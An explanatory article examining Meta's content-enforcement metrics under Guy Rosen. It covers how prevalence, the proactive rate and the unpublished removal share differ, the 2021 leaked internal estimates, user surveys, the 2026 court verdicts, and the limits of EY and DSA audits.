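# Criticism of Guy Rosen's integrity metrics and of Meta's automated moderation

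## Rosen's role and how Meta calculates its enforcement figures

Guy Rosen is an Israeli technology executive who from 2017 to 2026 led the work against harmful content on Facebook and Instagram, the two largest social networks owned by the American company Meta (itself called Facebook until October 2021). The company's rules forbid hate speech, nudity, threats and much else. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day. This is far more than human reviewers could check, so the company relies on AI to find most of the posts that break its rules. Since 2018 it has also published figures on the results. Rosen argued that these figures, above all the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking content, showed that the AI was reducing the harm people see. Critics have responded with leaked internal estimates, surveys of users, and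 evidence of wrongful removals and weak moderation outside English, and much of the disagreement is about what each figure counts.

Rosen came to Facebook in 2013, when it bought Onavo, a start-up he had co-founded. He told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that he spent his first years there on products that helped people around the world use the internet, and in 2017 became head of "integrity", the company's term for what the rest of the industry calls trust and safety. He was at first vice president of product management, and in that position he introduced the company's first public enforcement figures, which Fortune (2018) covered in May 2018. By April 2019, when Fortune (2019) quoted him on the "arms race" against people who spread false news, he was vice president of integrity.

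In *Guy Rosen*, a September 2018 Frontline interview, Rosen described himself as responsible for all of Facebook's safety and security work on the product and technical side. His teams built the tools that users need to report posts and reviewers need to judge them, and increasingly the programs that look for bad posts without waiting for a report. Rosen was also responsible for the figures that outsiders used to judge Facebook's removal of harmful content. According to Meta's May 2022 *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*, the team under the vice president of integrity led the production of these figures.

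In June 2022 Rosen became Meta's first chief information security officer, in addition to his existing duties. A memo from Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022), gave him "overall accountability" for abuse on the platforms and for the security of Meta's products, infrastructure and company information. The integrity and security teams both reported to him. He also continued to present the enforcement figures, and signed the announcement that marked five years of them, *Integrity and Transparency Reports, First Quarter 2023* (Rosen, 2023). In June 2026 he told staff that he was leaving after nearly 13 years and would stay some months for the handover, according to Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta’s CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure*. His successor, Assaf Keren, was named in July and had been chief security officer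 at the software maker Qualtrics, according to SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta*. Most of the statements that critics dispute date from 2017 to 2022, when Rosen worked only on integrity.

### From a score to a decision

As Meta (2022) described its moderation process that January, its AI teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or understand a text, and its integrity teams adapt these into classifiers. Each classifier is trained to score how likely a post is to break a particular rule, such as the one on hate speech or the one on graphic violence. A separate system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. Reviewers' decisions become training examples for the classifiers. The system also compares new posts with ones that Meta has already found to break the rules, and acts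 on copies and near-copies.

Demotion means showing a post to fewer people instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, the company demotes posts that its systems predict are likely violations but that have not been confirmed as violations. How far a post drops depends on, among other things, the system's confidence and how often the author has broken the rules before, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Meta can therefore reduce a post's views without ruling that the post broke a rule.

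The basic process has stayed the same, but the technology is changing. By October 2023 Meta was making most of its removals automatically. In January 2025 it disclosed that it had begun using large language models for a second assessment of some content before enforcement, a change that Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* noted. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* promised "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently outperformed existing ones in the company's tests, with people still making the hardest decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts.

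At every stage, someone has to set the confidence threshold at which the system acts. Meta illustrates the problem with three images: one with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. If the threshold is too low, the system will delete the true version along with the false one, and if it is too high, the system will let the screenshot through.

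In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 posts break the hate speech rule, and a classifier gives every post a score between 0 and 1. If the system deletes only posts that score above 0.95, it might delete 30, of which 29 broke the rule. That leaves one false positive (a post removed although it broke no rule) and 71 violations still up. If the threshold is lowered to 0.6, the system might delete 120 posts, 80 of them correctly. It then misses 20 violations but produces 40 false positives. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

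Rosen has been open about this trade-off. In a 2023 Snyk podcast, *The Intersection Of Integrity And Security With Guy Rosen*, he said there is "no perfect precision and perfect recall". Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. The nearest company-wide equivalent of recall is the removal share, which is the proportion of all rule-breaking content, or of all views of it, that Meta removes. Meta does not publish this figure. The company set a high threshold for removing hate speech automatically, which Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, defended as protection for people who describe or condemn the hatred they meet. This is a reasonable defence, but a high threshold means that automatic removal alone will miss a good deal of hate speech, and that reviewers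 and demotion have to deal with the rest.

### Content actioned and proactive rate

Meta publishes the figures in its Community Standards Enforcement Report (the "enforcement report"). The first edition, in May 2018, covered six types of violation. By the end of 2021, the report covered fourteen for Facebook and twelve for Instagram. Meta was publishing it quarterly by then, and switched to twice a year in 2026. The report's long-standing metrics are prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, the number of items users appealed, and the number Meta restored. Meta gave an unusually full account of the calculations in the May 2022 management report, which covers the last quarter of 2021.

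Content actioned, the simplest of them, is the number of items that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on for breaking its rules. In that quarter it came to 17.4 million items of hate speech on Facebook and 1.2 billion items of spam. The totals depend partly on how Meta counts. If Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five items, one for each photo and one for the post. The same post on Instagram counts as one. Content that Meta blocks before it appears does not count, and the company does not list demotion among its actions. The figure alone does not show whether a rise means that Meta caught more of the bad posts, that people posted more of them, or that the classifiers removed more innocent ones.

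The proactive rate is a share of that total:

proactive rate = items Meta found before a user reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on

Meta's proactive rate, the share of violating content it found before users reported it, was 95.9% for hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021 and 58.8% for bullying and harassment. Bullying is hard for a classifier to spot because the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. The rate includes posts that a system flagged and a human then judged, so it doesn't measure how much the AI removes unaided. If a user reports a whole Page and a reviewer finds a violating post on it, Meta also counts that post as its own find unless someone reported the post specifically.

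People easily misread the proactive rate. In 2018 Rosen told Frontline that Facebook's systems had flagged 38% of the hate speech it took down in the first quarter of that year, up from 23% in the quarter before. The interviewer took him to mean that the company had taken down only 38% of hate speech. Rosen corrected him, explaining that the 38% was a share of what Facebook had removed and that the rest of those removals came from user reports. People can also err in the company's favor, by taking a high proactive rate to mean that it removes most hate speech. In the invented example, with the threshold at 0.95, the system deletes 30 posts. If users report nothing, the proactive rate is 100% even though 71 of the 100 hateful posts stay up, because the calculation leaves out posts that nobody found. A rising proactive rate is good evidence that Meta depends less on its users to find what it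 removes, which was Rosen's stated aim, but it is not evidence about the removal share.

### Prevalence

Prevalence is meant to fill that gap. It is the estimated share of all content views that were views of rule-breaking content:

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta can't check every view, so it uses a sample to estimate the share of views that are of rule-breaking content. As Meta described it in 2022, the company draws a sample of content views from across Facebook or Instagram, either at random or by stratified sampling, which means dividing the views into groups and sampling each group separately. At least two human reviewers then label each item in the sample as breaking the rules or not, and a third person breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta uses these labels to estimate the rate for all views. Where violations are very rare,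 as with terrorist propaganda, it publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%". The sample covered the parts of the two networks that accounted for more than 90% of views, and several but not all languages.

Because Meta samples views, popular posts count more. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view.

Here is how the arithmetic might go. Say Meta samples 100,000 views at random and the reviewers find that 50 of them were views of hate speech. The estimate is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05%, which is 5 views in every 10,000. A different sample would have given a slightly different count. The usual 95% range for a share p in a random sample of n views is

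p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which here runs from about 0.036% to 0.064%, or roughly 4 to 6 views in 10,000. Meta publishes ranges of this kind. It explains them as 95% windows for a newer figure, in Meta's *Precision*, and if its prevalence ranges work the same way the samples must be large or cleverly stratified. To get down to the 0.02% to 0.03% that the company reported for hate speech on Facebook at the end of 2021, a simple random sample would need nearly 400,000 views.

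Such a range covers only the luck of the draw. Errors in labelling come on top, and when violations are this rare a small error goes a long way. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in every 10,000, the estimate in the example would rise by a fifth. This is more than a theoretical worry. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% within a quarter, and the company put the apparent increase down to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. (It also announced that AI tools would help with the measurement from the next reports.)

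Still, Meta has a good argument for preferring prevalence to its other figures. In explaining the metric, Facebook compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air and listed four reasons why people see harmful posts: the company finds the post only after people have seen it, the review takes time, the reviewer makes a mistake, or nobody detects or reports the post. A sample of views captures all four cases. The last matters most because content actioned and the proactive rate both leave out posts that everyone missed. By November 2020 the company was calling prevalence its "North Star" (Fortune, 2020), and Meta (2022) later recommended it as the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

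In 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, calculated that Facebook's prevalence figure could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week. The company told Fortune that nobody should use prevalence to make assumptions about the average user's experience, yet it also maintained that prevalence reflected users' experience more accurately than other measures. Both statements can be true of users taken together, but even when the average is low, a small group of people may see a great deal of abuse.

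Prevalence also depends on Meta's own rules. "We define the policies and then we first measure ourselves against them", Rosen told Snyk. A hurtful post that the rules allow doesn't count toward prevalence, so if Meta relaxes a rule, prevalence can fall even though people see the same posts in their feeds.

A change in prevalence also isn't enough to establish its cause. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which the company credits to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% in the same period, which the company attributes to world events. Either explanation may well be right, but crediting a fall to AI, as Rosen did, requires evidence beyond the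 fall itself.

The company once had a more ambitious measure in mind. When the first enforcement report came out in May 2018, its vice president of analytics, Alex Schultz, set out what he called a conceptual formula. In the words of Schultz, in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

Views are fairly easy to count, but impact is harder to measure. Schultz conceded that Facebook could not compare in numbers the harm of seeing terrorist propaganda with the harm of seeing a child abused. It could only sort harms into categories and deal with the worst first. For example, it would remove a nude photo that a man posted to take revenge on a former girlfriend before it removed an ordinary nude photo.

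Prevalence uses only the first factor, views, and divides it by all views on the network. Every view within a category therefore counts the same, so a view of the revenge photo adds as much to the nudity figure as a view of the ordinary one. Prevalence also falls by nearly half if people watch twice as much harmless video, even if they see just as many harmful posts. For some of the gravest harms, Meta published no prevalence figure. At the end of 2021, it reported acting on 19.8 million items of child sexual exploitation on Facebook, 99% of them before any user reported them, but published no prevalence for that category.

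## The 2021 leaks and the user surveys that contradicted the official picture

Until late 2021, outsiders who doubted Facebook's figures had little other data to check them against. *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reports the Anti-Defamation League's total of up to 10 billion hateful views a week, or 520 billion a year. That total was only Facebook's published prevalence, 10 to 11 views in every 10,000, multiplied by a very large number of views. The League made a better argument in the same report, that Facebook's algorithms can show more hate speech to people who already look for it. It also asked Facebook to publish how many posts users had reported for hate speech, and how much of the hatred targeted particular groups.

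In 2021 critics got hold of internal research. Frances Haugen, a data scientist whom Facebook had recruited in 2019, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including one about hate speech, arguing that Facebook had misled investors, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. On October 17 the Wall Street Journal published a report, also based on internal documents, on how well the company's AI enforced its rules. The most damaging numbers in the hate speech complaint and the Journal's report were employees' own estimates of the removal share.

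### What the employees estimated

A senior engineer and research scientist wrote the earliest of these notes in mid-2019. He doubted that Facebook would ever have a model that captured "even a majority of integrity harms", and he put the share of hate speech then being captured at about 2%. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement.

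The wording of these estimates matters because some versions count posts and others count views. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* includes the opening of the Journal's report. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of Haugen's television interview, quotes the 2021 document directly.

| Estimate | Share of what | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (2019) | views of hate speech that broke the rules | the Journal, in Fox Business |
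| about 2% | "the hate speech on the platform" | Haugen's complaint, in CBS News |
| less than 5% | "all of the hate speech posted to Facebook" | Haugen's complaint, in CBS News |
| 3–5% (March 2021) | views of hate speech | the Journal, in Fox Business |
| "as little as 3-5%" (2021) | "hate", with no unit | internal document, in CBS News |
| 0.6% (March 2021) | all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement | the Journal, in Fox Business |

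The Journal's 2% and the complaint's 2% almost certainly come from the same note, since the same sentence about 10–20% follows both. The Journal is also inconsistent, because its detailed figures count views but its summary says Facebook removes a low-single-digit percentage of posts. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* repeated the summary's claim.

The share of hateful posts removed can differ greatly from the share of views removed. If one hateful post gets 910 views and nine others get 10 each, removing the popular one takes down 10% of the posts but 91% of the views. Counting views also gives too little credit for fast deletions. A post that the software deletes within seconds gets hardly any views, so deleting it adds hardly anything to the share, although it is the best possible result. Unless the employees corrected for this, say by estimating the views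 a deleted post would have had, the 2% and the 3–5% somewhat understate the AI's performance. The "less than 5%" of hate speech posted doesn't have this problem if it counts posts, and its author called even that estimate optimistic. I would be surprised if the true share was anywhere near half.

The Journal also criticized Facebook's proactive rate. It reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the company more dependent on AI and "inflated the apparent success of the technology" in its public figures. Money may have been one motive, as the Journal put the cost of human reviewers that year at $104 million, according to ITPro.

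Suppose software finds 60 hateful posts and reviewers remove another 40 after complaints. The proactive rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. If reviewers then get less time and remove only 10 posts after complaints, the rate rises to 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, even though the software is no better and 30 more hateful posts stay up.

The cuts can't explain most of the rise that Rosen often cited, from 23.6% to over 97%. If the software had found the same number of posts throughout, removals that began with a complaint would have had to fall by about 99%. It is much more likely that the software found far more posts than before and that the cuts raised the percentage further.

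### Rosen's reply

Rosen first responded on October 3, the night of Haugen's interview, tweeting that the prevalence of hate speech was 0.05%, down by about half over three quarters. He credited "a vast majority" of the drop to the company's efforts. Two weeks later, hours after the Journal's report, he published a longer post denying that Facebook's technology was inadequate or that the company deliberately misrepresented its progress. He did not dispute the leaked percentages but objected that they measured the wrong thing.

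He argued that besides removing posts, Facebook used the technology to demote them, send them to reviewers, and stop recommending Groups, Pages and people that regularly post likely violations. Facebook had set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid mistakes, so the low removal share was partly a choice. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, likewise told the Journal that AI was just one of the ways the company tackled hate speech (The Next Web, 2021).

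Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate, which had passed 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said the company preferred prevalence for that reason. He mentioned that Facebook had committed to an independent audit of its figures. He attributed "a significant portion" of the fall in prevalence to better and wider use of AI, which was a more careful claim than the one in his tweet, but he gave no calculation for either claim.

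### How all the figures can be true

Suppose people put up 1,000 hateful posts and each gets one view, out of 2 million views of all content. Facebook removes 40 of the posts, and its software found 39 of those before any user reported them. Then:

removal share = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

proactive rate = 39 ÷ 40 = 97.5%

prevalence = 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.05%

These numbers are consistent with one another and close to the leaked estimate and both of Rosen's figures. The example also supports his point about demotion. If Facebook demotes the 960 posts it left up, so that half of them get no views, views of hate speech fall from 1,000 to 520. With total views unchanged, prevalence drops to 0.026%, even though Facebook still removes only 4% of the posts. However, a demoted post is still visible to anyone who finds it, and the Journal reported that the accounts behind such posts went unpunished.

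If "misleading" means false, these numbers don't support the charge. Rochefort and Rogoff, researchers at Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies' policies, similarly called the two sets of statements "not technically contradictory", but they also saw in them a long-standing strategy of leaving things out.

A true figure can still mislead if most people will misread it. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported, citing Facebook, that AI now removed more than 97% of hateful or dangerous content. In the example, that would mean at least 970 posts instead of 39. The article was about the post in which Rosen explained what the rate leaves out, so he is hardly to blame for the error. But it shows that a correct definition does little to prevent misreading once a number like 97% is in circulation.

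The charge of omission is stronger. Facebook's executives had long told the public that AI would deal with hate speech, and its employees had estimates of how much the AI removed. Prevalence was a fair measure of how much hate speech people saw, but it did not measure how much of it the AI caught. For that, Facebook published the flattering rate but not the unflattering one.

An omission of this kind would break securities law only if it was material to investors, which Haugen's lawyers would have to show. The SEC told CBS News that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. It is unclear whether the SEC ever acted on the hate speech complaint.

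### What users reported

In 2023, 33 American states sued Meta in a federal court in California, arguing in part that its enforcement reports gave a false sense of safety. According to Social Media Today, the states contrasted the reported rate of 10 to 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 with Meta's internal Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

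The gap looks enormous, but one number is a share of views and the other is a share of people. If each view has a chance p of being hateful, the chance of meeting at least one hateful post in n views is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 200, this comes to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A network can therefore have a prevalence of 0.1% while nearly a fifth of its users see hate speech.

The close match with the survey is a coincidence, since 200 views is an arbitrary choice. The formula also assumes that every user faces the same risk and that each view is independent of the last, and neither is true of a personalised feed. If a tenth of users received all the hateful views, and these made up 1% of their views, only about 9% of all users would see any hate speech in 200 views. The formula also assumes that users notice hateful posts and define hate speech as Meta does.

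Going by prevalence, one might expect more people to have seen hate speech than the survey found. The League's 10 billion hateful views a week, spread over Facebook's roughly 2.8 billion users in 2021, would be three or four per person. If they were distributed at random, nearly everyone would see at least one a week. Either a minority of users saw most of the hate speech, or many people scrolled past it without noticing, or the League's total was too high. The survey therefore does little to show that Meta measured prevalence wrongly, though it is good evidence that a prevalence of 0.1% does not mean almost nobody sees hate speech.

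The bullying figures also differ in what they count as bullying. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, from a separate suit, compares a published prevalence of 0.05–0.06% for bullying and harassment on Instagram with an internal survey from about the same time, in which 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying in the past seven days and 8.1% said they had been the target. At the published prevalence, a user with about 600 views a week would have roughly a 28.3% chance of seeing at least one violation. But Tennessee argues that most bullying on Instagram breaks no rule, so the prevalence figure excludes it, and that ordinary readers have no reason to know this.

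### Bejar's case against prevalence

The main witness for this argument is Arturo Bejar, who ran Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and was a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He returned because his daughter and her friends, from the age of 14, kept getting unwanted sexual advances and harassment on Instagram. He thinks prevalence covers only a small part of what distresses people. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the problems users reported during his first period at Facebook broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider, and a classifier trained on the rules will not catch a remark that only its victim understands.

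The 2021 Instagram survey that Bejar helped oversee asked more than 200,000 respondents what had happened to them in the past seven days, which limited how much they had to remember. In the first results for users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying, 39.4% had compared themselves with others and felt worse, and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. The researchers later revised the figure for unwanted advances to 13%. Tennessee's complaint gives the same 13%, along with 10.8% for bullying in that age group, so the revision seems to have roughly halved the bullying figure too. Corrections this large call for caution about the survey, but 13% in a single week is still a great many children.

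On October 5, 2021, between Rosen's tweet and his longer post, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the findings. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience every week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. That works out to about one successful report per 10,000 users. Bejar says Zuckerberg never replied.

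Bejar wants regulators to make companies publish such surveys every quarter, broken down by age, with plain questions such as whether a teenager received unwanted sexual advances in the last seven days. Prevalence measures this kind of harm especially poorly, because a message asking a girl for nude photos may get only one view.

Meta replied that the states had used "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". The surveys record what users perceived, and no reviewer checks the answers against the posts. Bejar defends asking users about their perceptions because their distress is real whether or not a post broke a rule. But the answers can't fully test Rosen's claim that AI had halved the views of rule-breaking posts. It could have done so without making much difference to experiences that the rules never covered.

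The states were still pressing their case in December 2025. In a filing that MLex (2025) summarised, they accused Meta of promoting its prevalence metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". They argued that what Meta published was misleading without the survey, not that Meta had a general duty to publish its research.

### The trials of 2026

A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, claiming that she had become addicted to social media as a child and suffered serious psychological harm. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Bejar testified on March 5 that Meta's leaders knew how much harm children encountered and were misleading parents about Instagram's safety. The plaintiff's lawyers used the 2021 survey to argue that the leadership had known. Meta's lawyers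 replied that Bejar had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant and knew little about the company's safety work after 2015. Under cross-examination, he agreed that he did not think Meta was intentionally designing its apps to hurt teenagers. The article also states that 60% of users reported being targets of bullying within a week, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.1% in Tennessee's complaint. The case was mainly about addictive design, so the enforcement reports were at most a side issue.

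New Mexico's child-safety case dealt more directly with what Meta told the public. According to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the jury considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's global head of safety had misled users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on March 24, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps.

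KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) explains the $375 million penalty as the maximum of $5,000 for each of 37,500 users on each of two counts: misrepresenting the platforms' safety and "unconscionable practices". The jury's instructions, quoted in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026), were to count people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury therefore counted misled users and did not have to decide whether Meta had calculated prevalence correctly. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal, adding that it was open about how hard it is to identify and remove harmful content.

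In September, New Mexico won a case against Meta that was separate from the child-safety one. It was largely about Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements in the 2016 election (MediaPost, *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation*, 2026), but it also covered content moderation. The jury found 26 of 29 public claims by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive (Hendrix, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, 2026). The five subjects included hate speech, misinformation and equal enforcement of the rules (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026). In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). On hate speech, this verdict is closer to Haugen's complaint than the child-safety verdict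 is, although her complaint was about deceiving investors rather than consumers.

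## What outside auditors checked and what they left out

When the leaks appeared in October 2021, no outsider had audited the enforcement figures, though Facebook had promised an audit more than a year earlier. When the company invited bids, Sarang (2020) wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that "no company should grade its own homework". Facebook chose the accounting firm EY (Ernst & Young) in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022. The charge that the figures were never independently audited was therefore true when Rosen defended them, but has been wrong since the audit was published. A narrower charge still holds, because neither EY nor an expert group that had reviewed the figures in 2019 checked whether reviewers labelled the sampled posts correctly, and prevalence depends on those labels.

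### The 2019 advisory group

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb describes the group's members as experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance. Their main task was to judge whether the published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Facebook gave them confidential information on how it detected, sampled and labelled violations, along with more detailed breakdowns of the metrics and access to the engineers and data scientists behind them. They received no user data and did not audit the data underlying the metrics. Facebook checked their report before publication, but only for confidential information.

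The group found prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate reasonable and in line with best practice, and likened them to the crime statistics that governments publish. It also thought Facebook's method of auditing its reviewers' accuracy was well designed "if executed as described", but the group had no way to check whether it was.

It made 15 recommendations, several of which anticipated later criticism:

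| What the group asked for | Facebook's answer in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rates for enforcement decisions | Hard to define because many posts are ambiguous; exploring a metric |
| The share of actions taken by software and by people | Possibly helpful in future |
| A check of reviewers' judgments against users' reading of the rules | Not meaningful, as users often don't know the rules |
| Prevalence for parts of the population | Perhaps not feasible with the current sampling |
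| Content actioned as a proportion of all violating content | Depends on an estimate of the number of violating posts |
| Anonymised or aggregated data behind the metrics | Exploring ways to give access |

Facebook did add the numbers of appealed and restored posts, but it did not publish a company-wide accuracy figure until December 2025, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included one called enforcement precision.

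The request for content actioned as a proportion of all violating content, which is the removal share, came in the same year that a Facebook engineer privately put that share at about 2% for hate speech. Facebook objected on technical grounds. A sample of views favours popular posts, so counting posts requires dividing each sampled post's weight by its number of views. A post with one view then counts a million times as much as a post with a million views, and the estimate can change greatly depending on whether a few obscure posts happen to be sampled. The sample also excludes posts that the software deletes before anyone views them.

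The group accepted that this approach would be limited. Facebook decided that a proper estimate would need a separate labelling programme and gave it low priority. A proper estimate was difficult to make, but employees were making rough ones anyway, and Facebook could have published one of those with a wide margin of error.

### The EY examination

EY examined only the fourth quarter of 2021. In an opinion signed on May 6, 2022 and included in Meta's management report, it found that the metrics were fairly stated "in all material respects," as was Meta's assertion that its internal controls were suitably designed. These controls cover how Meta collects, processes and totals the data, how it explains large changes, and who can access the systems. Under one control, Meta calculates each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and investigates any difference above 0.1%.

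EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or its "identifying, labeling, or actioning" of violating content. It also expressed no opinion on the appendix where Meta describes its sampling and its use of at least two reviewers per item.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sampled views were of hate speech, but the reviewers recognise only 50 because the other posts use slang they don't know. An accountant can confirm that every label reached the right database, that 50 views are labelled "hate speech", and that 50 ÷ 100,000 is 0.05%, and a second program will give the same answer. The true figure is 0.1%, but these checks don't detect the error because they don't test whether the reviewers labelled too few views or too many.

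Meta could have tested the weakest part of the measurement by hiring trained outsiders to relabel a random part of the sample without seeing the first labels. An accounting firm like EY is perhaps not the right body to judge what counts as hate speech. The fall in hate speech that Rosen cited in October 2021, and credited largely to AI, also took place before the quarter that EY examined, so no outsider has confirmed even the arithmetic behind it.

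Meta does not appear to have paid for a second examination. In November 2022, Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) cited EY's result next to a new accreditation from the Media Rating Council, which audits Meta's advertising products. The accreditation covers "brand safety", which concerns the content that appears near advertisements. Meta was still citing it in a 2025 filing on disinformation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) lists no new audit of the enforcement report.

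Still, Meta can fairly point out that it started the enforcement report voluntarily, explained how it calculates each metric, let the advisory group question Meta's engineers and publish its own conclusions, and paid for EY's examination. Meta also publishes prevalence figures that make it look worse, while some competitors publish none.

### Audits under EU law

Since then, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the law. Meta again used EY for the first round, which covered Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta (2024), EY reached a conclusion on 54 provisions and found full compliance with over 90% of them. EY also made five findings of partial compliance. Three of these concerned Meta's DSA transparency reports, which lacked required details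 such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation.

EY reached no conclusion on another 14 provisions, about a fifth of the total, because the European Commission was investigating Meta's compliance with them. For Facebook, these included the rules on how users report illegal content, how they challenge moderation decisions, and how the platform assesses and reduces risks to society. EY reasoned that the investigations might turn up evidence against Meta that EY did not have. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that the law allows no such exception and that an audit is most useful where regulators suspect a problem. He points out that another firm, FTI Consulting, audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and documented shortcomings.

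Later events support him. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced preliminary findings that Meta had made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge decisions, and had given researchers too little access to public data. EY had left conclusions open in all three areas. Meta maintains that it complies.

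Holznagel also found that EY and Meta had agreed that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law was vague, EY cited Meta's own definition if there was one, so, as with the enforcement report, it checked Meta against a standard that Meta had helped to set. For example, the law requires "timely" handling of users' complaints, and Meta defined this as 72 hours.

In the second round, the auditors issued no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because so many investigations were still open, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). (KPMG audited TikTok in the first round.) Across all audited platforms, 22% of the opinions on the main duty to report moderation activity were negative, down from 31% the year before. Some platforms had failed to publish how accurate their automated tools were in each EU language.

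Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) follows three articles of the law, which require figures on moderation, complaints, suspensions, users, staff and the accuracy of automated tools. They do not require prevalence, an estimate of how many views go to rule-breaking posts. An auditor could ask for prevalence as evidence when judging whether Meta had assessed its risks properly, but EY reached no conclusion on the main risk provisions in the first round.

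### When the labels or the rules change

No outsider has checked the labels, so the best evidence of how much they matter comes from Meta's own notes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to training that helped reviewers label violations more accurately. In the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, and the prevalence of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases "largely" to changes in reviewer training and workflows. It gave the same explanation the next quarter for the rise in nudity on Instagram.

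Going by the midpoints of Meta's ranges, the Instagram figure rose by more than half, from 0.065% to 0.10%. The fall in hate speech that Rosen credited in significant part to AI was of a similar size. Nothing suggests a change in labelling caused that fall, but readers could not have ruled it out from the published figures.

Meta records the effect of a method change in the quarter it makes the change, so figures from before and after are not comparable. For this reason, Social Media Today found it hard to tell whether the late-2025 increases meant anything. Meta could solve the problem by having newly trained reviewers relabel part of an old sample. If they also found 0.10% in the earlier quarter's views, the whole rise would be due to the training.

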